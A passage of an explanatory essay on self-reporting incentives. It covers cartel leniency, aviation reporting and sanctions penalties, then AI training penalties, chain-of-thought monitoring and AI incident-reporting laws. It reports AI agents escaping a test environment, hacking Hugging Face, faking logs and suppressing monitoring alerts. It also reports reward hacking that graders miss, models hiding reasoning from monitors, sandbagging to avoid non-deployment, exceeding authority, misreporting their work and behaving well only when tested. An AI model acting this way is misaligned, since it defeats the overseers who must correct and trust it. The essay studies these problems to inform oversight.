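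In a later experiment, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni and colleagues varied the fine and the probability of detection. With leniency, a high fine deterred cartels strongly even when the authority had no chance of discovering them by itself. The participants seem to have feared that their partners would report them. This is an exception to the usual finding that certainty deters better than severity. The formula explains it, since a firm that distrusts its partners still expects to pay d · F even if p is zero. The result may not apply to a lone polluter, who has no partner to distrust.

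Arlen and Kraakman point out that a company rewarded for reporting its employees might encourage misconduct to profit from both the misconduct and the reward.

Leniency also works less well where the authority relies on it alone. Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2015) estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of leniency applications to the Justice Department came after it had opened an investigation. Many of these firms were apparently responding to investigators as well as to distrust. In *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement*, Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2021) present a model in which leniency uncovers more cases the more effort the authority puts into its own monitoring, so the authority cannot replace investigators with confessions.

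The worked example shows the same risk for a single violator. If the state responds to a large number of $26 confessions by halving its base detection rate to 25 per cent, the cost of silence drops from $26.1 to $19.2. Silence then costs less than confessing, so violators stop reporting and go back to hiding.

Auriol and colleagues also worry that leniency may reduce competition after the case is over. A firm that escapes its fine may gain an advantage over rivals that pay theirs, and if the fines weaken those rivals enough, the market may become less competitive than it was before.

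### Incident reports in aviation

Pilots and air traffic controllers make mistakes that harm nobody but could cause a crash if repeated. Regulators want to hear about these mistakes, but a pilot who expects to lose his licence would rather say nothing. Since 1976, the United States has run a confidential reporting system in which pilots send their reports to the space agency NASA rather than to the aviation regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the pilots' names from the reports.

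If the regulator learns of the violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or a pilot with another violation in the previous five years. These limits partly address the objection that reduced penalties weaken deterrence. A pilot who chose to fly too low for fun is still penalized, and waiving the penalty for a pilot who misheard an altitude loses little deterrence because that pilot had not weighed the penalty.

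Until 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who reported a mistake risked punishment and exposure in the press. A new law that year protected those who reported within 72 hours, unless there had been an accident, sabotage or drug or alcohol abuse. The law also made it an offence to fail to report, or to breach the confidentiality of a report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an international aviation safety group, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

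Mistakes can hardly have become 65 times as common in a year, so most of those 980 events must be of a kind that controllers had previously not reported. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the law lowered r to zero by protecting those who reported, and at the same time it introduced a penalty for not reporting, so the figures do not separate the effects of the two changes. The number of reports also does not show that flying became safer, which depends on whether anyone used them to correct the causes.

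### What firms choose to disclose

Danish controllers had to report, but a company using the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy can choose which violations to disclose. Angelucci and Han quote the agency as saying that it "continues to receive hundreds of new disclosures every year". Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the disclosed violations tended to be relatively minor, and what companies risk by staying silent helps to explain why.

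Under the policy, the agency can waive the whole punitive part of a penalty but may still recover what the firm saved by breaking the rule. Suppose a factory forgot to file a form and saved nothing by the mistake. An inspector would have a 60 per cent chance of noticing, and the fine is $10,000. The factory would pay $6,000 on average if it stayed silent and nothing if it reported the mistake, so it reports it.

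The same factory has also saved $300,000 by discharging waste through a buried pipe. If inspectors find the pipe, the factory must repay that sum and pay a $1 million fine, but the chance of this is 5 per cent. Staying silent therefore costs $65,000 on average, while disclosing the pipe costs $300,000 even with the fine waived. The factory therefore reports the form but not the pipe.

The agency does better to raise the chance of finding the pipe than to let the factory keep the $300,000, which would make polluting profitable for any firm that confessed afterwards. If that chance were 25 per cent, staying silent would cost the factory $325,000, and it would disclose. Reports of missing forms still have some use if they free inspectors to look for pipes.

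### Heavy penalties and the American sanctions office

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces American economic sanctions against foreign countries and companies, imposes heavy penalties but reduces them for violators who report themselves. *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how OFAC moved toward fewer cases and larger penalties. In 2003 it took 153 enforcement actions against companies, with an average penalty of $22,858. In 2018 it took 7, with an average penalty of $8,231,676.

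The average penalty rose 360-fold while the number of actions fell by 95 per cent, which resembles Becker's prescription of rare and heavy fines. CNAS argues that the new approach also encourages disclosure, because companies gain more by coming forward when they fear a larger penalty, and that each report of an unintentional violation leaves OFAC more time to pursue deliberate ones.

Whether that follows depends on how the discount is set. If the fine for those who report is a fixed sum, a heavier fine for silence makes reporting more attractive. But OFAC's guidelines generally halve the starting penalty for companies that disclose, so the fine for those who report rises along with the fine for silence. In the worked example, the cost of silence rises more slowly than the fine because violators hide more.

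| Fine if caught | Cost of silence | Smallest discount that brings a report |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10.0 | 50% |
| $100 | $26.1 | 74% |
| $200 | $33.0 | 83% |
| $1,000 | $49.1 | 95% |

A 50 per cent discount leads violators to report themselves when the fine is $20, a level at which nobody bothers to hide, but not when the fine is $100 or more. An agency that raises its penalties and keeps the same percentage discount could therefore see fewer disclosures, even though violators who stay silent now face a worse outcome if caught. Cutting enforcement actions would reduce disclosures further if companies concluded that detection had become less likely.

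CNAS gives no figures for disclosures before and after the change, so its argument remains untested. Companies that broke the rules by accident may report anyway, because they have hidden nothing and a bank or business partner may hold a record of the payment. A company that stripped names from its payment messages has already put effort into hiding its violations and has more to explain, so halving an $8 million penalty may not persuade it to report.

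## Penalties for AI systems in training and testing

A reduced fine can persuade a company to report its own violation only if someone there compares the consequences of reporting with those of staying silent. Developers of AI systems can penalise misconduct without relying on such a comparison, because they can alter the system that misbehaved. But they can penalise only the misconduct they detect, so when recorded misconduct falls, the system may have stopped misbehaving or may be misbehaving in ways they do not detect.

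### What a penalty does in training

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text. Billions of adjustable numbers inside it determine which words are likely to come next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for computer code. The training software then adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.

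Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, may reveal an intention to misbehave that the answer does not show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious interactions, which the developer can then block or examine further.

A penalty in training is a deduction from the reward. It makes the penalised behaviour rarer by adjusting the system directly, whereas a legal fine deters only people who foresee it and want to avoid it. But a grader can deduct points only for misconduct it detects.

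Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of programming tasks honestly, and earns one point for each solution. It can also get the point every time by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The grader deducts two points whenever it detects this. If it does so with probability p, cheating earns 1 − 2p points per task on average, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so training favours honest work only if p is above 20 per cent.

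| Way of doing the task | Chance that the grader notices | Average reward, two-point deduction | Average reward, five-point deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Obvious cheating | 80% | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Less noticeable cheating | 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Barely noticeable cheating | 2% | 0.96 | 0.9 |

The two-point deduction gets rid of obvious cheating, but if the model happens to cheat in a less noticeable way, training will favour that over honest work. A five-point deduction removes the advantage of cheating that the grader detects one time in ten, but not of cheating that it detects one time in fifty. It also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly accused 5 per cent of honest attempts, honest work would earn only 0.35 points on average, and cheating detected one time in ten would again earn more.

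A model that cheats unnoticed during training gets the full reward, so the training software makes the same cheating more likely next time. OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 that treat this as the first thing to prevent. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend cleaning up the training tasks and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit them.

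Even accurate grading does not determine what a model learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. A model that loses points for cheating may similarly learn to avoid whatever the grader marks down, which includes only the cheating that the grader can detect.

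### Discarding a flawed model or retraining it

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 20 are flawed. A test flags 16 of the flawed models and none of the sound ones. The developer can discard those 16 or retrain them until they pass.

| What the developer does with the 16 | Models left | Flawed models left | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them as they are | 100 | 20 | 20% |
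| Discards them | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
| Retrains them and repairs half | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Retrains them and repairs nine in ten | 100 | 5.6 | 5.6% |

If retraining repairs half of the 16 and teaches the other half only to stop showing the flaw, 12 of the 100 models are still flawed, and all 100 pass the test. Retraining would have to repair more than about 95 per cent of the 16 to leave a smaller share of flawed models than discarding them does.

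The test can no longer distinguish repaired models from flawed ones that pass, but a model's test history still indicates how likely it is to be flawed. A model that passed the first time has about a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 50 per cent for one that passed after retraining. A developer that records only the final result loses this information.

Discarding looks clearly better here because the developer has 84 other models. A company that has spent months on a single model has a strong reason to retrain it. It can reduce the risk by keeping back a second test that it doesn't use in retraining. If that test caught half of the 12 flawed models, discarding those 6 would leave 6 flawed models among 94, or about 6 per cent. If the company instead retrained them until they passed the second test, it would need a third test to check them.

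### Penalising visible reasoning

A developer that reads a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought may want to penalise the plan. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that such penalties made misconduct harder to see in the model's visible reasoning. This may be because the penalty depended on what the text showed.

Developers have since accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders, which gives a weaker test of the same effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to its reward function while training three models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

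OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on its score.

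Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this conclusion. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident had caused. A rare effect that the measurements would miss remains possible. Suppose a model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. Since the affected attempts were 1.5 per cent of the total, the grader would have marked down 15 in every million attempts. The average scores would hardly move, yet in a very large training run the model might still learn to leave such remarks out. The reviewer tentatively estimates a 3 per cent chance that the accident suppressed remarks of this kind.

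These accidents do not contradict the 2025 result, because a grader that happens to see some reasoning applies much less pressure than one that deliberately penalises it. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and several of its properties did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents did in any released model. Redwood Research replies that other properties, such as rare admissions of bad intentions, may be more sensitive.

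Monitorability has nevertheless declined in at least one newer model. OpenAI had earlier found that reinforcement learning, at the scale used then, did not appear to reduce it meaningfully. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

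Nobody has shown that penalties on reasoning caused the decline in monitorability. *Monitoring monitorability* lists several other possible causes, including training that rewards short reasoning, and larger models that rely less on written working. Astra also uses recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model repeat internal computation without writing anything down. OpenAI considers the technique mostly or entirely unrelated to the decline, but the commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses doubt about this.

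The decline makes Astra's better results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. The flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitors caught half as large a share of its misconduct. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a larger improvement in a test of actions, which does not depend on what a model writes about its intentions. Faced with a difficult or impossible task, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Forkast adds that monitors which see only actions work better on Astra than on Sol. At least part of the improvement is therefore probably real, unless Astra behaved well because it recognised the tests.

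### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 respond to the problem by separating grading from monitoring. Under the guidelines, The Indian Express reports, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but monitors can still read it. This resembles the American aviation system in which pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models.

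The separation cannot be complete. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which could pass on any reticence the older ones had learned. A developer may also turn misconduct that monitors catch into a new test, then train its next model to do well on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this could favour models that misbehave only when they correctly believe they are unobserved.

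Penalties also come too late if a model can do serious damage during its training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

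When another model got onto the internet during training in September, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed this work on 1 October, with no internet access for the models in training. Removing access protects the outside world even if the model has learned nothing from the penalties.

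### Rewarding honest confession

The theory of self-reporting discounts suggests another approach: making violators better off if they confess than if they stay silent. OpenAI tried a version of this in December 2025 by giving a model one reward for the task and a separate reward for confessing honestly.

The scoring example shows why it matters to keep the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the task. Suppose a model has cheated on a task and earned one point. It is then asked whether it cheated, and a second grader awards another point if it judges the answer honest. This grader catches a false denial 70 per cent of the time. If confessing doesn't affect the task reward, a model that confesses earns two points, and one that denies cheating earns 1.3 on average. If the developer takes back the task point after a confession, confessing earns only one point, which is less than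 the average for denying.

Separate rewards do not make the model cheat less. An honest attempt, truthfully reported as honest, earns 1.6 points on average, less than the two points for cheating and confessing. The confession is useful because it shows the developer which tasks reward cheating and need repair. The method requires a second grader that can check at least some of the answers.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit small mistakes and tested whether it would then admit to larger secrets. They used 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, with two short conversations for each question, one containing a correct answer and the other a false one. In both, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the example reply was honest. The training used only these 770 conversations, none of which mentioned hidden aims.

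The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a second aim, and told it to keep that aim confidential. One task was to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only one airline's flights, which cost far more. Another was to plan a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden aim.

Each model's answers received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hidden aims the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The trained model scored 0.98. The untrained model scored 0 because it denied having a hidden aim every time. False confessions occurred in at most 1 per cent of cases. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of the secret aim from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. Giving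 the trained model an innocent cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

But the trained model pursued its hidden aims as successfully as before, and an outside monitor was no better at noticing. The training therefore improved detection without deterring the behaviour. A developer would still have to act on the confessions, and penalising them might again give the model a reason to stay silent.

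The researchers had also written each hidden aim into the model's instructions, so the model could find it there when they asked. A model may have much more difficulty reporting an aim it picked up gradually in training. Li and colleagues learned more from the model when they started with a multiple-choice question and moved to open ones, and they got poorer results when they asked whether its conduct had been harmful.

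### Changing what a model learns from cheating

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, found that the framing of the cheating changed what else the model learned. If the training instructions present an exploit as acceptable, the model is less likely to associate it with breaking rules in general. Unlike a penalty, this approach tries to limit what other misbehavior the model learns when its cheating succeeds.

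According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that the misconduct appears only in certain circumstances. A test that did not reproduce those circumstances would miss it.

Not every model that behaves badly in tests has this broader problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on an early version of OpenAI's model o3, from before any safety training, and found no misaligned behaviour. However, that model had rarely succeeded in reward hacking during its training, so it had little cheating to generalise from.

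Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other matters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone improved the results for reward hacking and deception, which suggests that the model learned something broader than how to pass particular tests. Later harmful training also eroded the good traits less easily. But these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it can recognise them.

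### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, which means the test no longer works as a surprise inspection. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results mislead the developer, as the results from the Arizona kitchens and Volkswagen's cars misled inspectors.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that o3 became more likely during training to recognise alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The share of these tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, before OpenAI had given it any alignment training. The share stayed at zero in tests of its abilities. OpenAI and Apollo also found that recognising a test affected how often the model misbehaved.

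Schoen and Nitishinskaya later looked more broadly at what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's story. In one test, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and signs of evaluation awareness became much more common as training went on. These signs did not become much more common in a second version, where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. The increase therefore seems to depend on what the model would gain by performing badly, much as the pollution gap in American counties grew when a penalty was close.

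OpenAI then put o3 through alignment training before releasing it. The results differed greatly from test to test.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in the released model | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in the released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

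Log falsification and reasoning about oversight both almost disappeared. The released model may have left the logs alone for the reasons OpenAI intended, or it may have learned not to write down what it recognised about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on ways to tell these apart. In the other test, both metagaming and misconduct increased despite the alignment training. In a third test, where models could falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

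A model can recognize a test without saying so, and counting how often it mentions tests would miss this. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore uses two measures. The first counts how often the model mentions testing unprompted. The second measures whether the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use by asking it which of the two a given record comes from. A model that distinguishes them well but seldom mentions tests deserves more suspicion than the first measure alone would suggest.

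Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether it then behaves worse. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with tests of whether models favour their own continuation. In one model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the bias nearly unchanged, but the model had originally used words associated with awareness in only 0.8 per cent of cases, so there was little to suppress. Increasing awareness cut the bias from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. This second result is more worrying for evaluators because it shows that recognising a test can make a model look better than it otherwise would.

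A single count of how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) examined what the model Qwen3-32B wrote when it thought a user was testing it. Sometimes it described a test of its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes a test of its limits. It complied with the user's request 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. When the researchers inserted text expressing one of these ideas at the start of the model's reasoning, its behaviour moved in the expected direction for 10 of the 11 texts. A developer could therefore halve the total number of mentions of testing without affecting those that make a model behave more safely under test.

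A model can behave well in a test without planning to deceive anyone. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic, or more inclined to give people what they seem to want, also made them better at detecting signs of a test. Such a model might behave well simply because the test makes the desired conduct obvious, and its results would still be a poor guide to its behaviour where nobody's wishes are clear.

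The problem already affects decisions about real models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, the document describing its safety tests, that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results can show. Astra's perfect score for staying within its authorised target is therefore less reassuring, although the reported figures do not show how often it recognised that test.

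In ordinary use, models seem to reason about oversight much less often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal programming conversations and 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT replies. They studied different models and counted different things in the two samples, so the figures cannot be compared. If good conduct in tests depends on such reasoning, a model may behave worse in ordinary use, where it rarely reasons this way.

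### Withdrawing a model

A developer can also respond to misconduct by taking a model out of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that a limited number of employees were using. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. It then designed new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and restored limited access.

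In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

Cancelling a model's release can prevent harm by incapacitation, as a prison term does. It does not deter the model in the way that a threatened fine deters a factory, because the cancellation changes nothing inside the model. Any replacement learns from this history only through what the developer puts into its training.

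A threat of withdrawal could influence a model that reasons about its own deployment, but the available evidence is not encouraging. In the test where a high score would prevent deployment, the released o3 deliberately underperformed in about a tenth of samples. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. The scenario was artificial and punished ability instead of misconduct, so it does not show how a model would respond if only misconduct led to withdrawal. But a model that expected detected misconduct to keep it out of use would have the same reason to hide that misconduct.

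Losing a release can still influence the developer, which may take more care with the next model or look for easier tests. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow releases but give it greater confidence in moving forward. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and having it keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what the company calls laziness but had become worse at staying within bounds, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the interview. Harsher penalties for exceeding authority might therefore produce a model that gives up too early, just as some banks refuse lawful business for fear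 of a fine.

Critics doubt that a better test result from a replacement model would show that it was complying rather than concealing violations. The commentary on Astra's system card questions whether some of that model's apparently better-aligned behaviour is good news or a warning sign. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has warned that wider use of techniques like recurrent depth could destroy developers' ability to monitor models' reasoning, Forkast reports. Developers would then have to judge a replacement by its actions alone.

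GPT-6.1 Astra at least failed its tests openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If OpenAI trains a successor until it passes the same tests, OpenAI will in effect have retrained Astra under a new name rather than discarded it. The successor's results would be more convincing on tests not used in its training, especially if it could not easily tell those tests from ordinary work.

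## Penalties for AI developers

OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved badly enough to shelve. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have created penalties that do not depend on the developer's judgement. Most of these penalties punish a company for failing to report an incident or for describing its safety work falsely, rather than for the harm its AI system did. How well they work therefore depends largely on whether a company that discovers an incident is better off reporting or hiding it.

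### What the laws punish

By December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 applied to the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were due to take effect in January 2027.

| Law | Largest penalty | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, withholding information or access, giving misleading information |
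| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Not publishing or sending a required document, not reporting an incident, making a false statement, breaking the company's own safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not reporting as required, making a false statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Violating the Act, which requires annual audits from 2028 |

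Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for intentional or negligent breaches. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Act defines these by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

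California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and its penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty clause, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not mention harm. A company that loses control of a model and reports the incident on time owes nothing under this clause, unless it also broke its own framework for managing catastrophic risks.

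Companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim made in September 2026 by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. No court has tested the claim. If California fined OpenAI for this, other developers might publish more assessments, or they might delete the commitment from their frameworks, which SB 53 allows if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

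California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly bill analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, where a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the New York reduction to the governor and calls the remaining stakes "modest". Illinois adopted the same amounts as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but it was the first state to require audits.

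### A breach that the law may not have covered

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define such incidents the same way.

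Three of the definition's four categories require harm that has already happened. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

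At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although public information at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought it would be harder to show a higher risk of catastrophe, since the breach had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

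Later findings make it easier to argue that there was deception. In late August, after the official had spoken, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Those agents were not in a test, so this comes closer to the law's last category than the Hugging Face breach did. A company could still dispute the catastrophic risk in both cases, and the legal duty has many conditions it could dispute.

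The reporting deadline also depends on what the company knows. In California it runs from discovery, and in New York the company has 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may never discover an incident, and one with a slow legal review may take weeks to determine that what it saw was an incident. In both cases the state goes without a timely report, even though the developer hasn't hidden anything in the ordinary sense.

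### Whether it pays to report

Suppose an AI company discovers that its agents broke into another firm's computers during a test. If it discloses this, it loses $100 million in business. If it stays silent, there is a 30 per cent chance that the incident surfaces anyway. It then loses the same $100 million and pays a $1 million fine for not reporting. On average, silence costs

0.3 × ($100 million + $1 million) = $30.3 million

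Disclosure costs the developer $100 million even if the law imposes no penalty for it. In the theory of self-reporting, violators come forward because doing so reduces their penalty, but here customers impose nearly all of the penalty, and a legislature cannot reduce that part.

It can add a penalty, X, for non-disclosure. The company is indifferent between silence and disclosure when

0.3 × ($101 million + X) = $100 million

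so X would have to exceed about $232 million. California's maximum is $1 million. The cap applies to each violation, so a company that hid twenty reportable incidents could face $20 million, but it would also have had twenty incidents to explain to its customers.

The company may be able to make silence safer by limiting who knows about the incident and cleaning up records. If spending $10 million on this cuts the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, silence costs only $20.1 million, and X would have to exceed about $800 million. The company would find this spending worthwhile even with no fine, because it has so much business to lose.

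#### Confidential reports

A company may lose much less by reporting an incident if only the authorities read the report. Suppose a confidential report costs it $2 million in staff time, lawyers and follow-up questions. The incident has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public whether or not the company reports it, so the possible loss of business no longer affects the choice. The company compares the $2 million with a 30 per cent chance of a fine for not reporting, and it reports if the fine is above about $6.7 million.

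Audits raise the chance that a company that stays silent will be caught. With public disclosure and a $1 million fine, that chance would have to reach 99 per cent before the company came forward. The next table shows the total fine for silence needed under different combinations.

| Chance that a hidden incident surfaces | Public report that costs $100 million | Confidential report that costs $2 million |
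|---|---|---|
| 30% | $233 million | $6.7 million |
| 60% | $67 million | $3.3 million |
| 90% | $11 million | $2.2 million |

In this example, confidentiality reduces the necessary fine more than even very thorough audits do. Only the two combined bring it below $3 million, the most that New York and Illinois can charge for a repeated violation. No case in the table brings it within California's $1 million limit.

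Californian reports are already exempt from public records requests, although the state may share them with the legislature and the governor (CalMatters, 2025). That sharing carries some risk for the company. If reporting raised the chance of a leak from 30 to 35 per cent, it would add $5 million to the company's expected cost, and the fine for not reporting would have to be about $23 million instead of $6.7 million.

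Secrecy also makes the reports less useful. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only of anonymised and aggregated information. A firm whose software has the flaw that an AI agent exploited would learn little from this. Arnold and Llerena describe how much outside researchers contributed by analysing the Hugging Face breach in public, and they suggest that governments be allowed to warn vulnerable companies. They would also let developers submit some reports later or in batches, so that engineers can deal with an incident before reporting it.

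#### Audits from 2028

Illinois's audits may not raise detection as much as the table suggests. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks once a year whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for handling incidents without searching its logs for signs of incidents that nobody recorded.

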